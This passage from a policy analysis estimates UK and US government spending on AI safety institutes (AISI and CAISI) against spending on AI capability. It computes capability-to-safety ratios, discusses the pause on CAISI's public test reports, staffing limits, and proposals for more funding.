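| Laboratory for AI Security Research | 0 | 8.2 | Launch funding of £8.22m, either already spent or all spent this year | Assumed | Unknown |
| Other defence and intelligence tests | 0 | 4.0 | Up to 50 people at £80,000 | Assumed | Unknown |
| Total | 62.8 | 107.6 | | | |

The £7.9 million for the Alignment Project is almost certainly too high. It is half of what remains of the project's £27 million after subtracting an assumed £5 million from AISI and the £6.2 million from OpenAI and Canada. Some of that remainder came from Anthropic, Microsoft and other private funders, so UKRI and ARIA must have given less.

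The October promises are too vague to include. AISI's additional £120 million still has no timetable. The AI Biosecurity Lab's £100 million over three years would be £33 million a year, more than any addition in the table, but only some of the threats it looks for will involve AI.

No entry in the table would make AISI's access to models more secure. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, credit AISI's early tests with finding dozens of vulnerabilities but note that the institute still relies on companies' goodwill.

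### Safety work in the United States

The American budget line is smaller and less purely about safety. Gates and Szakal justify the request for $28 million first by the need to speed up AI innovation, spread American AI around the world and dominate foreign competitors, and then by the need to test for cyber, chemical and biological dangers. Some of the centre's money may therefore belong under capability, though the table counts all $10 million as safety.

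| Item ($m) | Low | High | Source and method | Mark | Model access |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The centre's budget line | 10.0 | 10.0 | Congress's ceiling, also in ABC News | Measured | Over 40 evaluations; five companies; voluntary |
| Other AI work at NIST | 0 | 45.0 | Congress's $55m floor, less the centre's $10m | Sum inferred, safety share assumed | None reported |
| Supercomputer time | 0 | 8.0 | The cost of a tenth of Isambard-AI | Assumed | Unknown |
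| Lent staff | 0.3 | 5.0 | 20 specialists, from a day a month to full time | Assumed | Through the centre |
| National Science Foundation safety grants | 0 | 6.7 | $20m programme over three years | Assumed | None reported |
| Defence assurance | 0.9 | 33.2 | Low: five nuclear specialists for six months. High: 5% of military AI research | Assumed | Anthropic's Claude, for nuclear risk |
| Total | 11.2 | 107.9 | | | |

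Every American entry except the budget line depends on a guess. Counting all of NIST's other AI research as safety work is generous. The 5% share of military research is more than double the 2% used earlier as an illustration. The grants programme may have ended, and private money paid for part of it. A realistic total is probably well below $107.9 million, though almost certainly above $11.2 million.

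### One year of capability spending

For Britain, the simplest measure of civilian capability spending is the £1.6 billion that UKRI will spend directly on AI over the four years from 2026/27, or an average of £400 million a year. Some of it will support "responsible and trustworthy AI", so counting it all as capability spending slightly overstates the imbalance. The £2 billion that Civil Service World reported for the AI Opportunities Action Plan gives a similar figure of £440 million a year over four years, after subtracting AISI's £240 million. The two programmes may overlap, so adding them together could count some spending twice.

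The American equivalent comes from NITRD (2026), whose AI category for fiscal 2026 totals $1,834.0 million. Subtracting $664.4 million of military research and NIST's $47.8 million, which presumably includes the safety centre, leaves $1,121.8 million. These figures come from the President's request, and Congress may have provided more. The same calculation with enacted budgets for fiscal 2025 gives $1,476.6 million.

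Both sums already include much university research. The wider count adds only AI research that appears under other headings. American agencies estimate their spending on this research, and the civilian part outside NIST is $928.5 million. UKRI mentions "significant additional AI investment" in the rest of its budget but gives no figure, so the table uses an assumed share of 1% to 5%. The rest of the budget is £8,852.2 million, out of a 2026/27 total that DSIT (2026) put at £9,252.2 million.

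| Capability spending | Low | High | How the yearly figure was reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK: UKRI's AI programme | £400.0m | £400.0m | £1.6bn over four years |
| UK: AI in UKRI's other research | £88.5m | £442.6m | Assumed 1% to 5% |
| UK: public computing | £60.0m | £277.8m | Isambard-AI alone, or with new machines |
| UK: Sovereign AI Unit | £0 | £125.0m | Up to £500m over four years |
| UK: military AI | Missing | Missing | |
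| UK total | £548.5m | £1,245.4m | |
| US: civilian AI research | $1,121.8m | $1,121.8m | One-year request |
| US: AI in other civilian research | $928.5m | $928.5m | Agencies' estimates for one year |
| US: military AI | $718.4m | $13,482.3m | Research only, or the Pentagon's wider request |
| US: public computing | $0 | $489.9m | Half of civilian computing not already counted |
| US total | $2,768.7m | $16,022.5m | |

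The high figure for British computing has three parts. Isambard-AI costs about £60 million a year. DSIT's roadmap lists £1 billion for expanding the AI Research Resource, but UKRI lists £286 million of computing among its own plans, so the figure includes only the remaining £714 million, or £143 million a year over five years. The Edinburgh supercomputer will cost up to £750 million and will also serve sciences other than AI, so the figure includes half its price, or £75 million a year over five years.

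The Sovereign AI Unit's low estimate is zero because the unit may spend its money on company shares, which the OECD leaves out of research budgets. DSIT's 2026/27 memorandum provides a rough check on the estimates for computing and the unit, recording a one-year increase of £150.3 million in the Digital Economy Unit's capital budget, mainly for the AI Research Resource and Sovereign AI. This increase is more than the low estimates but well under half of the high ones, so spending may start slowly and rise towards 2030.

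Estimates of American military AI spending depend mostly on what counts as AI. NITRD's figures cover only research. CDO Magazine's *Pentagon Seeks $13.4 bn for AI and Autonomy FY 2026 Budget Request* (2025) reports a much larger request of $13.4 billion, of which $9.4 billion was for aerial drones. The high estimate uses this request instead of the Pentagon's research figures, which the request probably already includes, and adds the nuclear weapons agency's $82.3 million.

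Britain also spends money on military AI. The blank entry means that the British totals are too low by an unknown amount.

### The three ratios

Each ratio divides capability spending by safety spending. When both totals are expanded, the same-rule test requires counting them equally strictly or equally generously, so the table pairs low estimates with low and high with high. Avoiding double counting reduces the British capability total by £0.6 million in the low estimate and £19.9 million in the high one, and the American total by $0.9 million and $47.9 million.

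| Ratio | United Kingdom | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Budget line against civilian capability spending | 400 / 60 = 6.7 | 1,121.8 / 10 = 112 |
| Only safety expanded, low | 400 / 62.8 = 6.4 | 1,121.8 / 11.2 = 100 |
| Only safety expanded, high | 400 / 107.6 = 3.7 | 1,121.8 / 107.9 = 10.4 |
| Both expanded, low | 547.9 / 62.8 = 8.7 | 2,767.8 / 11.2 = 247 |
| Both expanded, high | 1,225.5 / 107.6 = 11.4 | 15,974.6 / 107.9 = 148 |

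Expanding the count only on the safety side makes the imbalance look smaller in both countries, and much smaller in the United States if the high estimates are right. But expanding it on both sides makes the imbalance look larger than it did from the budget lines alone, whether the low or the high estimates are used.

That result is uncertain. The British ratio of capability to safety spending falls to 4.9 if safety spending is at its high estimate and capability spending at its low one, and rises to 19.8 if the reverse is true. The corresponding American figures are 25 and about 1,430. Anyone who defends the lower figures on the grounds that safety work is unusually well hidden would have to explain why the same secrecy and loose labelling don't also hide capability spending.

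The American ratio of 112 is about 17 times the British ratio of 6.7, mostly because of the difference in safety funding. UKRI's £400 million is about $537 million at the October exchange rate, so by these measures the United States spends roughly twice as much as the United Kingdom on civilian AI research. The American safety centre gets about one-eighth as much as AISI.

### The inputs that matter most

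Starting from the low estimates on both sides and changing one input at a time shows which guesses matter most.

| Input changed from low to high | Ratio before | Ratio after |
|---|---|---|
| UK: AI's share of UKRI's other research, 1% to 5% | 8.7 | 14.4 |
| UK: public computing | 8.7 | 12.2 |
| UK: AISI's share of Isambard-AI, 1% to 20% | 8.7 | 7.2 |
| US: military AI, research only to $13.4bn | 247 | 1,387 |
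| US: NIST's other AI work, none to all of it | 247 | 49 |
| US: defence assurance | 247 | 63 |

The most important unknown for Britain is how much AI research UKRI funds outside its AI programme. AISI's supercomputer time matters much less, though it gets far more attention in descriptions of the institute. Military AI spending could also matter, since each £100 million would raise the British ratio by 0.9 to 1.6.

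The United States recount depends most on the definition of military AI. Removing the $9.4 billion for aerial drones from the high estimate reduces the ratio from 148 to 61, which is below the original 112. So whether the American imbalance grows or shrinks in a generous count depends on whether drone spending is treated as AI spending. Some of that money buys software that lets drones navigate or choose targets, and some buys airframes and engines. The $13.4 billion figure doesn't separate the two.

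The research-only count is less sensitive to definitions, but a fair count of research alone could still lower the American ratio, and the public record is too thin to rule this out. With $2,768.7 million of capability spending, the ratio stays at 112 if total safety spending is $24.7 million, which is $14.7 million more than the centre's budget. A third of NIST's other AI work would be enough to make up the difference.

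The military figure for fiscal 2027 could be larger still:

- Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Seeks $75 Billion for Drones in Record Budget Ask* (2026) reports a request of $54.6 billion for the Defense Autonomous Working Group, an office that tests drones and related systems and had $225.9 million the year before. Only $1 billion of the request is in the Pentagon's base budget, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon officials broadly detail 55 billion drone plan under DAWG* (2026).
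- MeriTalk reports $58.5 billion for AI and joint command systems, including $46 billion for a "sovereign AI arsenal" that will take several years to build.
- The Department of War's *DoW FY2027 Mandatory Funding Overview* requests $102.5 billion for "Next Generation Technology and Autonomy", in a part of the budget separate from annual appropriations.

These sums probably overlap. The drone office's $53.6 billion outside the base budget and the $46 billion arsenal total $99.6 billion, close to the $102.5 billion in the Department of War's overview, so adding all three would count most of the money twice. If Congress approved the $102.5 billion and the Pentagon spent it over five years, military AI and autonomy would cost $20.5 billion a year, about 50% more than the high estimate above.

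Civilian computing may also grow. The newsletter *President Releases FY 27 Budget Request* lists $1.2 billion for seven AI supercomputers at two national laboratories, more than the $1,121.8 million in the first American ratio.

Larger budgets for the institutes themselves would lower the ratios. If AISI had £100 million a year, the first British ratio would fall from 6.7 to 4. If Congress gave the American centre $28 million, the first American ratio would fall from 112 to 40, which is still ten times the new British ratio.

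### What a tenfold cut would require

Hidden safety work would change the argument about underinvestment most if it cut the first ratio tenfold. With capability spending fixed, that would require total safety spending to be ten times the budget line.

In Britain that means £600 million, or £540 million more than AISI's budget. The high estimate of that extra spending is £47.6 million, less than a tenth of the amount needed. The missing money would be larger than UKRI's whole AI programme, and nothing in the public record suggests that Britain has a safety effort of that size. A secret one would need thousands of staff, since £540 million would employ 6,750 people at £80,000 each.

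In the United States, a tenfold cut needs only $90 million more because the centre's budget is so small. The high estimate, $97.9 million, is just enough. But it includes $45 million for NIST's general AI work and $33.2 million that comes from assuming 5% of military AI research is safety work. Removing either amount would bring the total below $90 million.

Direct evidence of defence work on this scale is weak, since most of the known awards are worth a few million dollars each. About 1% of the Pentagon's "Classified Organization" budget would fill the gap, but the share actually spent on this work is secret.

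The safety spending target also rises with capability spending. A ratio of 11.2 would require about $247 million of American safety spending under the low estimate of capability spending and about $1.4 billion under the high one. Even the lower figure is more than twice the high estimate of safety spending.

### The eight-to-one gap

Britain's budget lines are eight times as large as those of the United States. The following ratios compare the two governments' safety spending, with the British totals converted to dollars.

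| | US low ($11.2m) | US high ($107.9m) |
|---|---|---|
| UK low ($84.3m) | 7.5 | 0.8 |
| UK high ($144.4m) | 12.9 | 1.3 |

The gap between the two countries probably shrinks, because the United States has more places where safety work might go uncounted and a much smaller safety institute budget, so counting that work would raise its total proportionally more. The gap could nearly vanish if the high estimates are right for both countries. It would reverse only if American safety work were near the top of its range and British work near the bottom, and only if the count included the $45 million for NIST's general AI research. Without that money, Britain stays ahead by 1.3 to one even in the case most favourable to the United States.

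The gap between the two institutes is harder to close because most of the extra American money pays for work that the centre doesn't direct. Counting only budgets, supercomputer time and lent staff gives AISI between $81 million and $98 million, and the American centre between $10 million and $23 million. The American range is generous, since it treats 20 taskforce members as full-time staff of the centre, but AISI would still have at least three and a half times the centre's resources.

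The ABC News comparison is reasonable for the two institutes, but it is misleading if readers take it to mean that the British government does eight times as much safety work as the American one.

### Other official tallies

NITRD's tally covers more of the American government than any other figure used here, but it has no subtotal for safety. Its $2.8 billion for AI leaves out most military spending and, according to Federal Budget IQ's *Federal AI and IT Research and Development Spending Analysis*, classified programmes.

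NITRD's online dashboard gives a total of $3.0 billion for fiscal 2024, while its newer supplement gives $3.9 billion. Pentagon spending can explain most of the difference, because the supplement includes it and NITRD describes the dashboard as a count of nondefence research. Without the Pentagon's $805.6 million, the supplement's total is $3.1 billion, within about 3% of the dashboard's. The two still divide the money differently between the AI category and other categories, so agencies may also have changed what they call AI.

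In Britain, the safety and regulation section of DSIT's January update lists four sums: £240 million for AISI, £11 million for the assurance fund, £3.6 million to build regulators' AI skills and £8.9 million for a fund that supports regulators more broadly. They total £263.5 million, 91% of it for AISI. Spread over four years, that is about £66 million a year, close to the low estimate of £62.8 million.

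The high estimate is £42 million above DSIT's list, mainly because it includes supercomputer time, security work, ARIA's research and contributions from the Alignment Project's other funders. DSIT had no reason to include these in a progress report on its own plan. Most of the £42 million rests on assumed shares and headcounts, so DSIT's list may be closer to the truth.

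## Does the recount remove the underinvestment?

A government can underinvest in AI safety in at least three ways. It can spend too little compared with what it spends on making AI more capable, give an institute too little money for its assigned tasks, or turn down safety work that would do more good than what it funds instead. Critics who quote budget lines often seem to mean all three, but a ratio of capability to safety spending directly measures only the imbalance between the two.

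The ratio of UKRI's AI budget to AISI's does not measure whether AISI has enough money for its work. If Britain halved UKRI's AI programme and left AISI alone, the ratio would fall from 6.7 to 3.3, but AISI would have the same models to test and the same staff to test them. If ministers doubled AISI's duties without changing either budget, the ratio would stay at 6.7, although AISI would be much worse funded for its job. UKRI's spending does affect AISI's workload indirectly, since more capable AI needs more testing, but the effect is weak because companies fund nearly all the leading models that AISI tests.

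The ratio of 6.7 also doesn't measure what another pound would achieve. Suppose AISI's £60 million prevents an expected £300 million of harm. If another £10 million would prevent £30 million of harm, Britain is probably spending too little. If it would prevent only £4 million, the money should go elsewhere, even though the institute as a whole is excellent value.

### The argument that budget comparisons mislead

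The argument against relying on budget lines has four premises:

1. Safety institutes use substantial resources outside their budgets.
2. Those resources do safety work.
3. They are large compared with the budget line.
4. The figures for capability spending have no omission of similar size.

If all four are true, the real imbalance is much smaller than the reported one.

Both institutes use outside resources, the most important of which is access to unreleased models. The American centre also has a $10 million loan, split over two years, from the Technology Modernization Fund, which finances federal agencies' technology projects. Together with $10 million from Congress, this gives the centre about $15 million this year, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. If the centre has to repay the loan, some of the money for today's extra capacity will come out of later budgets.

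The argument also needs to know how much they use, and neither AISI's hours on Isambard-AI nor the TRAINS members' hours are public.

It is also unclear how much of the outside work concerns safety. Even the American centre's own work is mixed. NIST's example projects include studies of how much AI raises productivity and field tests of which systems users prefer, which mainly help people who buy and sell AI. They also include checks on whether benchmarks are statistically valid and whether one AI model can reliably mark another's answers, and a test of a model's knowledge of biological weapons may depend on those methods. Some of NIST's $45 million of other AI work therefore counts as safety work, but probably not all of it.

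The premise about size is weak for Britain, where the recount adds between 5% and 79% of AISI's budget and the higher figure is mostly guesswork. It is more plausible for the United States, where the loan alone equals half of the centre's budget line. Money is arguably the wrong measure for some expertise, because no salary would quickly produce another nuclear weapons designer. That is a good reason to report such expertise separately, but a resource with no meaningful price can't shrink a gap measured in dollars.

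The least convincing claim is that capability figures have no similar omission. Under the same-rule test, the argument holds only if the safety total grows by a larger percentage than the capability total. The table compares the two increases, with the loan included in the American figures.

| Count | Increase in safety total | Increase in capability total |
|---|---|---|
| UK, low estimates | 5% | 37% |
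| UK, high estimates | 79% | 206% |
| US, low estimates | 62% | 147% |
| US, high estimates | 1,029% | 1,324% |
| US, high estimates without aerial drones | 1,029% | 486% |

Capability spending grows by more in every row except the last. In Britain, the argument holds only if safety is counted generously and capability strictly. The American case is closer. Even with the loan, the ratio of capability to safety spending rises from 112 to 171 on the low estimates and to 141 on the high ones, but it would fall if drones didn't count as AI. It would also fall if only research were counted and slightly more than a fifth of NIST's other AI work were safety work.

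Budget comparisons are therefore incomplete in both countries. There is little reason to think they exaggerate Britain's imbalance, but they could exaggerate America's. Showing that they do would require figures for what NIST and the defence agencies spend on safety.

### The argument that outside resources hide the gap

A critic can accept that all this capacity exists and still argue that it shouldn't reassure anyone, because whoever supplies it can withdraw it, direct it to other purposes or keep the results secret. AISI did not get early access to Mythos 5.1 in the autumn, and Reuters reported a plan to move three of the American centre's senior officials to the White House.

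The clearest case of secrecy began in June 2026. On 9 June the Wall Street Journal, citing unnamed sources, reported that administration officials had told the American centre to pause its public reports on AI models. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* reported that the pause would last while the government implemented the president's new executive order on AI security. A month earlier, the Commerce Department had removed details of the centre's testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI from its website without explanation, Transformer reported.

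At least one senator wrote about the halt in June, although the AP dates Congress's questions to August. Ted Budd, a Republican, asked the two White House officials who oversee AI and cyber policy to let the centre publish its research "to the extent possible". Budd (2026) supported the administration's security aims and accepted that models could expose serious weaknesses in national infrastructure. But he argued that published tests help other researchers, and that the centre's findings on security flaws in DeepSeek's models had helped American businesses avoid unsafe Chinese systems.

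In August Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on competition with China, wrote to the commerce secretary. Khanna (2026) asked for an explanation by 1 September of the blocked reports, the missing agreements and the departure of two directors. He was especially concerned that the centre had stopped publishing findings on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models.

The halt was partial. In July, UK AISI and CAISI jointly published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), before the planned release of the weights of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Khanna quoted the assessment's finding that the model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting cyberattacks. UK AISI also kept publishing on its own, and that month it released results for two other open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro.

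A short pause could be justified, because the order's process for measuring cyber abilities is secret and officials might have wanted to decide what had to stay secret before publishing more. But the administration finished the order's testing framework by August, and in November ABC News still described the centre as having stopped publishing. Either officials were still implementing other parts of the order, or the pause had continued after the original reason for it had ended.

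If secrecy is a reason to discount off-budget work, it also applies to the tests paid for by the centre's own budget, whose results the public could no longer see after the halt. Two people familiar with the centre told Transformer that testing continued, so the same $10 million was buying tests from which the public learned much less. Developers may still have received the results and fixed their models, but a company choosing between two models could not see them.

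Budgets can be cut too. The centre's $10 million is a ceiling, so it could receive less, and the House spending bill for fiscal 2027 would cut NIST's research programmes by $119 million, according to House Appropriations Committee Democrats. But a budget cut usually takes months and leaves a public record, whereas a company or agency can stop helping in a day without telling anyone.

A count could allow for this by discounting resources that may not last. If a resource worth £10 million a year has a 30% chance of ending halfway through the year, its expected value is £8.5 million. Even that may be too high, because access to models is most likely to become contentious when a new model is unusually dangerous, which is also when testers need access most.

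### Why borrowing can still be the best option

Borrowed capacity has advantages, especially when an institute needs rare expertise for a short time. Suppose the American centre needs a nuclear weapons specialist for 20 days a year. Assuming a specialist costs $350,000 for a year of 220 working days, those 20 days cost about $32,000. Hiring someone for the whole year would cost 11 times as much, and the recruit might wait months for a security clearance.

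Budd made a similar point about computer security. He praised the National Security Agency's "world-class cybersecurity expertise" and wanted the agency and the centre to work together. In her Federation of American Scientists article, Liu proposed research centres such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory as outside assessors. Their contracts restrict outside work, so they don't depend on money from the AI companies whose models they would assess. They could therefore be more independent than a partner such as Scale AI, and they could also be quicker to use than a new laboratory.

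But borrowing specialists works less well for jobs that last all year. Someone has to maintain the test software, negotiate with developers and decide which questions to ask the visiting specialist. If the centre has too few permanent staff to do this, more visitors may just give them more to organise.

### Seventeen tasks for one small centre

The American centre's seventeen tasks under the AI Action Plan fall into six areas: AI security research, national security tests, analysis of global competition, the science of measurement, coordination between agencies, and voluntary standards. Including the loan, the centre has about $880,000 per task. At an assumed $250,000 per person, that would pay for three or four people on each task if the centre spent nothing on computing or travel.

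An equal division is artificial, because a memo on foreign AI costs much less than a programme of tests. If a thorough test takes 300 person-days, as assumed earlier, 20 tests a year would need about 27 people, who would cost $6.8 million and leave about $8 million for everything else. This makes the complaint that the centre has too little money plausible but doesn't prove it, since many tests are probably much shorter.

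The government's behaviour is stronger evidence. The administration that assigned the tasks also requested $28 million for the centre. In July 2026 Michael Kratsios, the White House science director, told a House committee that testers are hard to recruit because they can earn more in the private sector. He wanted talented people to serve temporary "tours of duty" and said this "does require resources", FedScoop reported.

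In another sign of strain, Transformer found that OpenAI's published safety report for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable listed several vulnerabilities found by AISI and none found by the American centre. AISI has more than three times as many staff, so a shortage of testers at the centre could explain the difference. But the centre might also have found flaws that it reported only in private.

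More money would not get every task done. Khanna quoted one instruction to study whether Chinese models follow the Communist Party's views and to publish the results "as appropriate". The centre had published evaluations of Chinese models before the halt, so it probably did not stop for lack of money. The phrase "as appropriate" also makes it easy for officials to say they have followed the instruction.

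No comparable list of tasks exists for AISI, so its budget is harder to judge in this way. The extra £120 million promised in October at least suggests that ministers no longer thought the planned allocation was enough.

### What another dollar would buy

Extra resources are worth little if an institute lacks something else it needs to use them. Economists call resources that work this way complements. A simple model treats the number of tests an institute can complete as the smallest of three limits:

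tests = min(staff days / 300, models available, tests the computing can support).

Suppose an institute has 20 testers who each work 220 days a year, access to 30 models, and enough computing for 50 tests. Then

tests = min(4,400 / 300, 30, 50) ≈ 14.7.

Doubling the institute's computing or giving it access to more models adds no tests, even if a cloud company would charge millions for the extra computing. Hiring ten more testers raises the total to 22 tests at a cost of $2.5 million, or about $340,000 per extra test. Once the institute has 41 testers, access to models becomes the limit and further hiring adds no tests.

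Real institutes have more flexibility, because computing can replace some human work. Software could read the logs of simulated attacks, for example. Suppose output instead depends on staff L and computing K according to L^0.7 × K^0.3, and models are not in short supply. Doubling computing then raises output by 23%, while doubling staff raises it by 62%. Free computing still helps an institute with few people, but much less than it helps one with many.

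The American centre seems closest to the staff limit. Kratsios's remarks point that way, and so does the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, a draft bill that two House members, the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, released for discussion in June (Obernolte and Trahan, 2026). The bill would remove a 15-person cap on hiring by NIST's director under a special authority for technical experts, and would let the centre pay staff up to the vice president's salary. If those hiring rules are the obstacle, a larger budget would help less until Congress changes them.

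AISI, with more than 100 technical staff, is more likely to be limited by access. During the autumn dispute with Washington, another £10 million would not have given it access to Mythos 5.1. It could have spent the money on open-weight model research, which might still have been worthwhile but is a different kind of safety work.

Work that institutes had to turn down would be better evidence of the value of more spending. If the American centre declined early access to five models in a year because its testers were busy, the case for hiring would be strong. If models rarely arrived and testers had time to spare, negotiating for access before hiring would be better.

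### Proposals for more money, and doubts about them

Supporters of a larger American centre disagree widely about how much money it needs. The April letter to Congress from ARI and its allies asked for an increase but named no sum. Neither Budd nor Khanna asked for extra money in their letters about the halt. The other proposals are more specific.

| Proposal | Yearly funding | Multiple of the current $10m | Status |
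|---|---|---|---|
| AI Security and Innovation Act | $20m | 2 | Approved by a House committee in June 2026 |
| Administration's request | $28m | 2.8 | Fiscal 2027 budget request |
| Draft Great American AI Act | $100m | 10 | Discussion draft from June 2026 |

The AI Security and Innovation Act would establish the centre in law, so that an administration couldn't simply abolish it. The House Science Committee approved the bill by 29 votes to none. The bill also provides for a study of whether the centre should move elsewhere in the Commerce Department or become an agency there, with recommendations on its powers and funding (House Science Committee, 2026).

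Roll Call (2026) reported that some members wanted to give the centre more than $20 million, but the committee put off changes to its funding. Transformer attributes the delay to a procedural rule that kept the bill within a ceiling set by the spending committee. The science committee's Republican chairman, Babin, said he "fully" supported the amendments and thought the funding should perhaps be even higher. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI told Transformer that $20 million would let the centre do what it already does "a little bit better, and a little bit more".

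The far more ambitious draft from Obernolte and Trahan would authorise $100 million a year for fiscal 2027 to 2029, more than AISI's current budget. Authorising money only permits Congress to provide it later, so the centre could receive much less. The draft also lists 27 duties, including licensing the organisations that audit AI companies, so even the full amount would be about $3.7 million a year per duty. The section that establishes the centre would expire after three years, which could discourage people from joining, even though offering stability is one of the main reasons to codify the centre.

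The draft would let the centre charge fees to auditors and large AI developers and spend them without a further vote in Congress. Comparisons based on the centre's appropriation would then omit the fees, much as today's comparisons omit the loan. The centre would also need companies' consent to publish information they supplied, so a tenfold increase in funding might not make its tests much more visible. Transformer reported in July that the full bill had little chance of passing in the current Congress, mainly because most Democrats objected to its limits on state AI laws, though its sponsors were trying to pass parts of it separately.

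Few people in these debates openly argue that the centre has enough money. Resistance to more funding comes more from general pressure on NIST's budget and from the view that companies can do much of the work. In September President Trump asked AI companies for "tremendous self-policing", according to the AP. If companies tested their own models thoroughly and honestly, the government could spend less on testing, but it would still need skilled staff to check that they had. The administration hadn't said how it would monitor them.

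A more serious concern is that no one may act on the extra tests. In June the centre appears to have tested an Anthropic model days before the government used export controls to force the model offline, but the centre's findings seem to have had little influence on that decision. Transformer argues that even a budget as large as AISI's might not give the centre enough authority, because neither AI companies nor other agencies have to listen to it. The Obernolte and Trahan draft addresses part of this problem by guaranteeing the centre's director a place in White House discussions of AI policy.

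Authority matters less when a developer wants to fix its model. Testers can reduce risk without any legal power if they find a way around a safeguard and the company repairs it. Testing without authority is least likely to help when a flaw is expensive to fix or fixing it would delay a profitable release. A government could then double the number of tests and get little extra safety unless someone had the power and the willingness to act on the results.
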